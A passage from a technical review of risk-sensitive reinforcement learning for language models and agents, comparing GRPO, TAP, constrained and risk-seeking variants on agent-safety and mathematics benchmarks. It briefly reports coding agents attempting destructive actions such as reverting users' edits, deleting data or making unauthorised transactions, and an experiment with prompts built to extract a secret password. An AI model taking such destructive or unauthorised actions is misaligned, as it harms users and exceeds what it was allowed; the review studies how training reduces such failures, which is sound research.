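Fading may not be the full explanation. Rewards converge if the agent learns to check, but an agent that always acts directly keeps running into hazards, so its rewards stay spread out. In the pricing-table task, their standard deviation would remain 0.48. Without rescaling, training with λ = 2 would then be about half as risk-averse as TAP throughout. A run on raw rewards with λ = 4 would show whether rescaling matters because it keeps risk aversion constant or because it increases risk aversion.

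### Why larger penalties did not replace risk aversion

The obvious alternative to a risk measure is a larger penalty for harm. In the pricing-table task, multiplying the penalty by 8 lowers the average reward for acting directly from 0.74 to 0.25. Checking earns 0.64, so an agent that maximised average reward should check. Yet the GRPO agents trained with this penalty still did damage in at least 94% of hazardous episodes.

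Dong and colleagues attribute this to GRPO's rescaling. A larger penalty also raises the group's standard deviation, so most of the increase cancels out. In a group of 32 with one harmful attempt, that attempt's score cannot fall below −√31, or about −5.6, however large the penalty. The larger penalty doesn't affect groups without a harmful attempt, which still discourage checking.

Their proof shows that a larger penalty can have only a limited effect, but not that it has no effect. In the group of ten attempts, multiplying the harmful reward by 8 raises the check's score from −0.07 to +0.21. An unlimited penalty would raise it to +0.33, compared with +0.97 under TAP. The larger penalty therefore encourages checking in this group, but only weakly, and 40 training steps may have been too few for it to have much effect. Dong and colleagues add that the agents didn't check more even where the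 larger penalty reduced harm. A better test of whether risk aversion is necessary would combine the larger penalty with a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

A constraint on harm avoids part of this problem. Dong and colleagues tested the version from *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026). It sets a limit on the average rate of violations and increases the weight on avoiding them while the agent exceeds that limit. It also rescales rewards and violations separately before combining them, so that changing the weight on one constraint doesn't change the influence of the reward or the other constraints. Girgis and colleagues report that the method kept to its limits better while maintaining or improving task performance on a gridworld, a driving benchmark and a mathematics task.

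Dong and colleagues' conclusion that the constraint leaves harm and completion close to GRPO's holds on SafeTask, but not on all of CAPE-Bench. On CAPE-Bench, the constraint reduced Gemma's harm rate from 98.6% to 67.6% with almost no loss of completion, and OLMo's from 86.1% to 71.5% with a 1.2-point loss. TAP reduced harm much further but lowered completion more.

The constraint might also have worked better with different settings. An agent that always acts directly causes harm in only about 12% of all SafeTask episodes, so a limit near that level would hardly restrict it. The paper's list of hyperparameters doesn't include this limit. The weight on the constraint also needs time to grow. Girgis and colleagues trained their small gridworld agent for 512,000 episodes, whereas the SafeTask runs used about 20,000 and the CAPE-Bench ones about 10,000.

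### General ability

Dong and colleagues tested general ability with IFEval, which measures instruction following, and the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which measures whether a model calls the right tools. The function-calling rows below show unweighted means of the eight BFCL categories the paper reports.

| Model and test | Before reinforcement learning | GRPO | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|
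| Qwen3-8B, instruction following | 83.0 | 82.8 | 82.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, function calling | 86.2 | 85.0 | 86.0 |
| OLMo-3-7B, instruction following | 82.3 | 83.0 | 82.8 |
| OLMo-3-7B, function calling | 67.9 | 68.8 | 68.1 |
| Gemma-3-4B, instruction following | 72.8 | 71.9 | 74.1 |
| Gemma-3-4B, function calling | 68.0 | 67.5 | 64.4 |

(All figures are percentages.)

For Qwen and OLMo, TAP and GRPO score within about a point of each other. For Gemma, TAP scores 3 points lower than GRPO on function calling, mainly because of the two categories that test whether a model detects that no available tool applies. In the first, accuracy was 50.8% before training, 54.2% after GRPO and 37.5% after TAP, a gap of about 17 points between the two methods. In the second, it was 57.0%, 69.7% and 42.4%, a gap of about 27 points.

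According to the paper's summary, TAP "largely preserves" general capability, but the discussion of function calling covers only Qwen and OLMo. Gemma's drop in accuracy is too large to leave out. It may be a side effect of the training, since an agent that has learned to make an extra call to check before acting may also call a tool when it should call none. That can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen's harm rate on SafeTask fell slightly more than Gemma's, yet Qwen's accuracy in these two categories barely changed.

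Dong and colleagues give two reasons why TAP should preserve ability. The first is that refusing a task also earns a low reward, so TAP penalises it "just as strongly" as harm and the agent can't escape the penalty by doing less. Their formula doesn't support this. Suppose that out of 32 attempts, 27 act directly and earn 0.9, four cause harm and earn −0.7, and one refuses and earns 0. TAP gives the harmful attempts a score of −6.7 each and the refusal +0.42, whereas GRPO would give the refusal −1.24. TAP can thus make refusing more likely when a group contains harmful attempts. The agents' high completion rates show that they rarely gave up, but that may be because they rarely refused before training.

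The second reason is that TAP concentrates each update on a few attempts and gives the rest nearly equal positive scores, so most behaviour should hardly change. This is plausible, but Dong and colleagues did not measure how far either method moved the model from its starting point, and they trained without a KL penalty. Short training at a low learning rate could also explain why most scores barely moved, especially since the same was true for GRPO. Comparing ability at equal KL divergence would separate the two explanations.

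### Making rare failures predictable

Even after risk-averse training, a developer may not know how bad the remaining failures will be, because the worst ones may never appear in testing. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) train the model so that a small test predicts its worst failures more accurately. They start from a forecasting method by Jones et al. (2025). The method scores each test input by how close the model comes to failing, fits a straight line to the highest scores, and extends the line to estimate the worst score among many more inputs.

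The forecast fails if deployment contains a rare kind of input that the test lacks. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore split the training inputs at random into a small test set and a large simulated deployment set, compute the forecast's error, and train the model to reduce it. Training could reduce this error by making the model riskier, so they block the parts of each update that would raise an input's risk score.

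In the main language-model experiment, Qwen3-0.6B had to keep a password secret when given prompts designed to extract it. The training reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60, compared with less than 6 for training that only minimised the risk of a leak. Both methods lowered the highest leak probability by about 40 orders of magnitude.

How much the model changed depends on where the change is measured. At the first generated token, training for predictability gave a KL divergence from the original model 149 times smaller than direct risk minimisation did (0.0064 against 0.95). But that token almost always opens the model's private reasoning. At the first token of a reply, with reasoning turned off, the divergence was only 1.8 times smaller (1.35 against 2.44). Sampled replies show the side effects more clearly. The models trained for predictability answered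 14 to 16 of 16 ordinary prompts normally, about as many as the original model, while those trained to minimise risk answered 0 to 9 normally.

The choice of token also mattered during training. In early runs on toxic prompts from real users, Schwarzer and Niekum applied the KL penalty at the first generated token, and both methods ruined the model's replies. They then applied it at the first token of the reply and limited how far the risk scores could move. With this gentler version, the models answered 79 of 80 ordinary prompts normally, and the squared forecast error fell by a factor of 3.2. But it reduced risk much less in the password game, where it lowered the highest leak probability by only 2.6 orders of magnitude.

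They also trained an agent to cross a grid in which rare layouts contain many traps. Average return rose by 27% over the starting policy, compared with 18% for training that maximised return directly, and the worst case also improved more. These results suggest that robustness need not lower average performance, but the evidence is limited because they measured the average on tasks that both methods also used in training, and the direct method may have stopped short of its best average. They did not test the language models on standard benchmarks of general ability.

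### Deployed models

A brief search of developers' publications found no report of a deployed model trained on a tail-focused objective. The closest example is in OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), which describes training a coding agent to avoid destructive actions. OpenAI had noticed that its coding models were more likely to attempt such actions when they came across a user's edits. It therefore added a simulated user who made conflicting edits during reinforcement learning, and rewarded the model for not reverting them.

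This approach makes a rare hazard common in training and rewards the right response directly. It needs no risk measure, but the developer must know which hazard to simulate. OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions, such as deleting data or making unauthorised transactions. A risk-neutral training method could have produced that change in behaviour.

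Apple has published a related method, *RVPO*, for training with several rewards at once. It penalises responses that do well on most criteria but badly on one, so it addresses risk across criteria instead of across repeated attempts. Apple reports that the method's accuracy stayed competitive on GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. Some developers may already use tail-focused training without disclosing it, but unless they report the results, there is no public evidence of how it affects average performance in a widely used model.

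## Experiments on mathematical reasoning

For mathematics problems with known answers, a simple program can replace the reward model. The model being trained writes out its reasoning and marks its final answer, and the program gives a reward of 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. Average performance is therefore easier to measure than in the preference experiments, where the judge could be wrong. In most of the mathematics experiments, risk-sensitive training matched or beat ordinary training on average accuracy. But a wrong answer to a mathematics problem does no lasting damage, so the results are better evidence of how well each method learns than of how well it protects against rare harm.

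### One attempt or many

Two models with the same pass@1 (the average success rate in one attempt) can have very different pass@k (at least one success in k attempts). Suppose one model always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, while another solves every problem half the time. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. The first model also has a pass@32 of 50%, but the second model's is almost 100%.

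The loss in average performance here is a drop in pass@1. A higher pass@32 helps a user only if there is a way to identify the correct answer among the 32 samples.

Ordinary training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@32. In *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO and tested it on six sets of competition problems. Average pass@1 rose from 9.9% to 11.8%, but pass@32 fell from 27.9% to 21.0%. They attribute this to GRPO making solutions that were already common more likely and rarer ones less likely, including some that were the only correct solutions the model had produced.

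### Which problems get the most weight

Since the average and the tail don't conflict on a single pass-or-fail problem, risk-sensitive training can differ from ordinary training only in how much weight it gives each problem. *SoftmaxGRPO* (Hernandez, Koo and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for this weight under several methods, based on how often the model already solves the problem. The table applies these formulas, and the matching one for risk-averse training, to problems with three success rates. Each row is scaled so that a problem solved half the time has a weight of 1.

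| Training | Solved 10% of the time | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average success | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO, usual form | 1.7 | 1 | 1.7 |
| Risk-seeking, λ = 2 | 2.2 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Risk-seeking, λ = 10 | 2.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Risk-averse, λ = 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Risk-averse, λ = 10 | 0.6 | 1 | 5.0 |

(The risk-seeking rows use groups of 16 and 8 answers, as in the experiments below. The GRPO and risk-averse rows assume large groups.)

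Risk-seeking training here uses the entropic formula with the signs reversed, so it emphasizes the best attempts at each problem. This gives hard problems more weight, because successes on them are rare. Risk-averse training emphasizes failures, which are rare on easy problems, so it gives easy problems more weight.

Standard GRPO is also not exactly risk-neutral across problems, because dividing by the group's standard deviation gives extra weight to very hard and very easy problems. Outperforming it is therefore not quite the same as outperforming a method that maximizes average success. Jiang and colleagues leave out the division, so their baseline is a better test of whether risk-sensitive training lowers average performance.

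### Stressing hard problems with RiskPO

Ren, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *RiskPO*, give low scores more weight by counting the lowest fifth 1.5 times, the middle three fifths once and the top fifth not at all. A single answer scores only 0 or 1, which is too coarse for this weighting, so they group questions in fives. The model writes ten answers to each question, and the method shuffles the answers into ten bundles, each with one answer to each of the five questions. A bundle's score is its number of correct answers, from 0 to 5.

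Every answer in a bundle then gets the same training signal. If the cut-offs for the lowest and highest fifths are 2 and 4 correct answers, the signals for bundles with 0 to 5 correct answers are −5, −3.5, −2, −1, 0 and 0. Each extra correct answer raises the signal by 1.5 up to the lower cut-off, by 1 between the two cut-offs, and by 0 beyond the upper one.

Ren and colleagues argue that bundling also helps on questions where all ten answers are wrong, which give GRPO no signal. But the signal for those answers depends only on the results on the other four questions in the bundle, so it can't show which wrong answer was closer to being right. Bundling may still keep the model's answers varied, since the signal is never positive and each update makes some of the sampled wrong answers less likely.

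They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small open reasoning model, and measured pass@1:

| Test | Problems | GRPO | RiskPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| AMC | 83 | 56.6% | 60.8% |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 79.2% | 81.8% |
| Minerva | 272 | 27.1% | 29.5% |
| OlympiadBench | 675 | 39.6% | 41.2% |
| Average of the six | | 40.4% | 46.7% |

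RiskPO is ahead on every test, but the two AIME sets contribute 4.4 points of its 6.2-point average gain, and it solved four more problems on each. If all 1,590 problems count equally, the gain is 2.6 points. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that the AIME sets are small, and they also plot averages over repeated attempts, which still favour RiskPO. A version of GRPO without the division by the standard deviation averaged 40.0%, so the division doesn't explain the gap.

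On the training problems, the two methods had almost the same average reward, but RiskPO did better on the lowest-scoring bundles, so it must have done slightly worse on the other bundles. Part of its advantage on the tests could therefore come from their larger share of hard problems. That probably isn't the whole explanation, because RiskPO also gained on MATH-500, where both models solved about 80% of the problems.

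RiskPO and GRPO differ in more than their objectives. RiskPO limits the size of each update per answer, whereas GRPO limits it per token. RiskPO also has settings that GRPO lacks. In a second experiment, on easier problems, Ren and colleagues varied the bundle size, the cut-offs and the extra weight on the lowest fifth. RiskPO's chosen setting, the best of the 20 they list, averaged 68.25% accuracy, against 66.55% for GRPO. The other 18 settings that used bundles averaged 67.4%, so choosing the best setting may account for about half of the 1.7-point gain.

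Without bundles, accuracy fell to 65.80%, below GRPO. Risk aversion probably did not cause the drop. As long as between 20% and 80% of answers are correct, the signal for a single answer is 0 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. This is ordinary training on the average, but without GRPO's comparison between answers to the same question. Omitting that comparison makes training noisier, which could explain the lower score.

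### Stressing the best attempts

Ren and colleagues also tested a risk-seeking version of RiskPO, which gives extra weight to the highest-scoring bundles and ignores the lowest. Its accuracy on MATH rose from 52% to only 54%, compared with 56% for the risk-averse version. But Jiang and colleagues found that risk-seeking training helps.

The two results are compatible because one method applies risk to bundles of questions and the other to attempts at a single question. A high-scoring bundle tends to contain easy questions, so stressing the best bundles neglects hard questions. Jiang and colleagues stress the best attempts at each question, which gives hard questions more weight. Both successful methods therefore shift effort towards hard problems, although one is called risk-averse and the other risk-seeking.

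Jiang and colleagues built a toy problem with 100 possible actions to show why risk-seeking training can keep a model exploring. The best action earns a reward of 1, but the policy starts out concentrated around another that earns 0.6. With ordinary training, the policy stayed at 0.6, while with risk-seeking training at λ of 4 or more, it found the best action.

The training signals show how this happens. Suppose that of 16 attempts, 14 earn 0.6, one earns 1 and one earns 0. The average is 0.5875, so ordinary training slightly reinforces the 14 familiar attempts, giving each a signal of +0.01. At λ = 8, the single attempt that earned 1 raises the standard above 0.6, so the familiar attempts each get a signal of −0.07 and the policy moves away from them.

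This exact mechanism needs a reward between failure and full success, which a pass-or-fail checker doesn't give, so in the mathematics experiments the benefit has to come from how training weights each answer. If one of 16 answers to a hard problem is correct, risk-seeking training at λ = 2 gives it 2.3 times the signal that ordinary training does. If 15 of 16 answers to an easy problem are correct, each of the 15 gets less than half the usual signal. The model therefore learns more from rare successes and less from problems it already solves reliably.

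The table shows average accuracy over the six test sets at λ = 2, with pass@1 first and pass@32 second, in percent.

| Model and training problems | GRPO | Risk-seeking |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, DeepMath | 21.4 / 37.5 | 21.3 / 42.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DeepMath | 26.6 / 45.3 | 28.6 / 48.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO | 24.5 / 40.0 | 26.4 / 44.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH | 23.7 / 41.8 | 24.8 / 43.4 |
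| Qwen3-4B-Base, MATH | 27.7 / 48.1 | 30.3 / 53.1 |

Pass@32 rose by 1.6 to 5.0 points. Pass@1 rose by 1.1 to 2.6 points in four of the five settings and fell by 0.1 in the fifth. The methods shared their learning rate, batch size and number of answers per problem, so this is good evidence that risk-sensitive fine-tuning doesn't greatly lower pass@1. However, the table doesn't show how much results vary between training runs, and five of the six test sets have only 30 or 40 problems.

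Risk-seeking training slightly lowered performance on easier problems. For the 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepMath, 3% of test problems went from always solved under GRPO to usually solved under risk-seeking training, while 1% went the other way. Another 8% went from never solved to sometimes solved, and 3% went the other way. The gains on hard problems outweighed the losses on easy ones, but average accuracy could fall on a test made up mostly of easy problems. The smallest model lost 2.1 points on MATH-500, the easiest of the six sets.

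A stronger shift towards hard problems seems to lower pass@1. Jiang and colleagues also ran two earlier methods that train on pass@k more directly, with k = 4. On the three combinations of model and data where they tested both, these methods scored 0.1 to 1.6 points below GRPO on pass@1 and 3.7 to 5.8 points above it on pass@32. Barakat and colleagues similarly found that training on pass@8 lowered pass@1.

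Some of the pass@1 gain may come from how Jiang and colleagues sampled answers in the tests. They sampled from all tokens during training, but in testing only from the most likely tokens that together had 70% of the probability. This restriction probably helps a more varied model, because it removes unlikely tokens that would have led to mistakes. During training, without this restriction, the average reward rose more slowly with risk-seeking than with GRPO. Both methods discarded problems where all 16 answers were right or all were wrong, so they may have learned from different numbers of answers even with the same batch size.

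### A comparison that changes only the formula

Hernandez and colleagues use the same risk-seeking formula as Jiang and colleagues, apart from a constant factor. They keep the model, data, reward, group size, KL coefficient, learning rate and training budget the same as for GRPO. Their temperature is the inverse of λ, so the temperatures they use, 0.1 and 0.3, correspond to λ = 10 and about 3.3.

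| Model and task | GRPO | SoftmaxGRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K (school word problems) | 73.5% | 75.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Countdown (arithmetic puzzles) | 57.7% | 58.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, DeepMath | 50.9% | 51.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, GSM8K | 80.2% | 82.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Countdown | 50.9% | 60.4% |

The gains on GSM8K are the most convincing. For the smaller model, Hernandez and colleagues report the best of 14 combinations of temperature and group size, an option that GRPO lacks. But with the same group size as GRPO, the model scored at least 75.0% at all three temperatures up to 0.5, so tuning explains only a small part of the 2.3-point gain. The 0.4-point gain on Countdown, also the best of 14, could easily be luck. The larger model's 9.5-point gain on Countdown is largely due to a weak baseline, since GRPO did worse with 3 billion parameters than with 1.5 billion.

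The gains probably come from SoftmaxGRPO giving less weight to problems the model already solves almost every time. On GSM8K, problems with a success rate of at least 90% accounted for 36% of GRPO's updates, measured by gradient size, and 10% of SoftmaxGRPO's. GRPO gives these problems extra weight because it divides by the standard deviation, so leaving out that division might produce some of the same gain. The language-model comparisons don't include that baseline.

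The sweep over temperatures doesn't show how well training on average success would work. At a temperature of 10, the formula is almost the same as training on average success, and accuracy on GSM8K was only 52.5%. But a high temperature also shrinks the training signals, which Hernandez and colleagues give as a reason for the drop. A proper comparison would train on average success with signals of normal size.

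### Keeping mathematical ability after later training

Robustness can also mean that a model keeps an ability when someone fine-tunes it for another purpose. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) train a model so that even the worst policy later fine-tuning could produce, within a fixed KL divergence of the current one, performs as well as possible. This amounts to training on entropic risk, because of the link between entropic risk and worst-case distributions described earlier.

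Qwen2.5-Math-7B was first trained on mathematics with either GRPO or the paper's method, FRPO. Each resulting model was then fine-tuned on 25,000 programming examples and tested again on mathematics, using MATH-500. The paper's risk parameter is the inverse of λ, so the values below are converted to λ.

| λ | Mathematics before | Mathematics after | Programming after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (GRPO) | 73.0% | 42.3% | 62.5% |
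| 0.1 | 73.0% | 44.5% | 62.2% |
| 0.25 | 73.2% | 61.0% | 61.2% |
| 0.5 | 73.0% | 64.5% | 62.4% |
| 1 | 73.0% | 63.1% | 62.0% |
| 2 | 73.4% | 53.6% | 61.8% |
| 5 | 73.4% | 59.3% | 61.7% |
| 10 | 71.6% | 54.6% | 61.7% |

At λ = 0.5, FRPO kept 22 points more mathematical accuracy than GRPO, with no loss on the original task and almost no difference in programming. The similar programming scores suggest that FRPO did not forget less simply because it learned less from the second stage. Even the 1.4-point loss at λ = 10 is within the sampling error of a 500-problem test, so these results show no clear drop in performance at any setting.

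The size of the benefit is less certain. Accuracy after fine-tuning drops to 53.6% at λ = 2 and rises to 59.3% at λ = 5, which suggests that the first stage of training varies from run to run. The reported averages cover three repeats of only the second stage. Still, every FRPO model kept more accuracy than the GRPO model, and six of the seven kept at least 11 points more.

In a separate experiment on safety training, Sabbaghi and colleagues did find that FRPO slightly lowered the average safety reward. When later fine-tuning had barely changed the models, the GRPO model had the highest average reward, but it fell below the FRPO models as fine-tuning continued. A developer who never fine-tunes an FRPO model again would get the slightly lower reward with no benefit in return.

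### Hard problems and rare harm

Training that gives hard problems more weight can improve average accuracy because the model still has the most to learn on them. Rare harm, however, often occurs on tasks that look easy. If an agent completes a task safely nine times in ten and causes harm once, its success rate under a pass-or-fail reward is 90%. Risk-seeking training at λ = 2 would give this task less than a third of the weight it gives a task that the agent completes 10% of the time.

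A heavier penalty for harm doesn't make risk-seeking training safe either. In the earlier example, the agent acts directly in nine of ten attempts, causing harm in one of them, and checks first in the tenth. Training on the average reward gives the nine direct attempts a combined signal of +0.03. Risk-seeking training at λ = 2 raises it to +0.12, so it would push the agent about four times as strongly to skip the check. The higher pass@1 in the mathematics experiments is therefore not evidence that an agent could be protected against rare harm without lowering its average performance.
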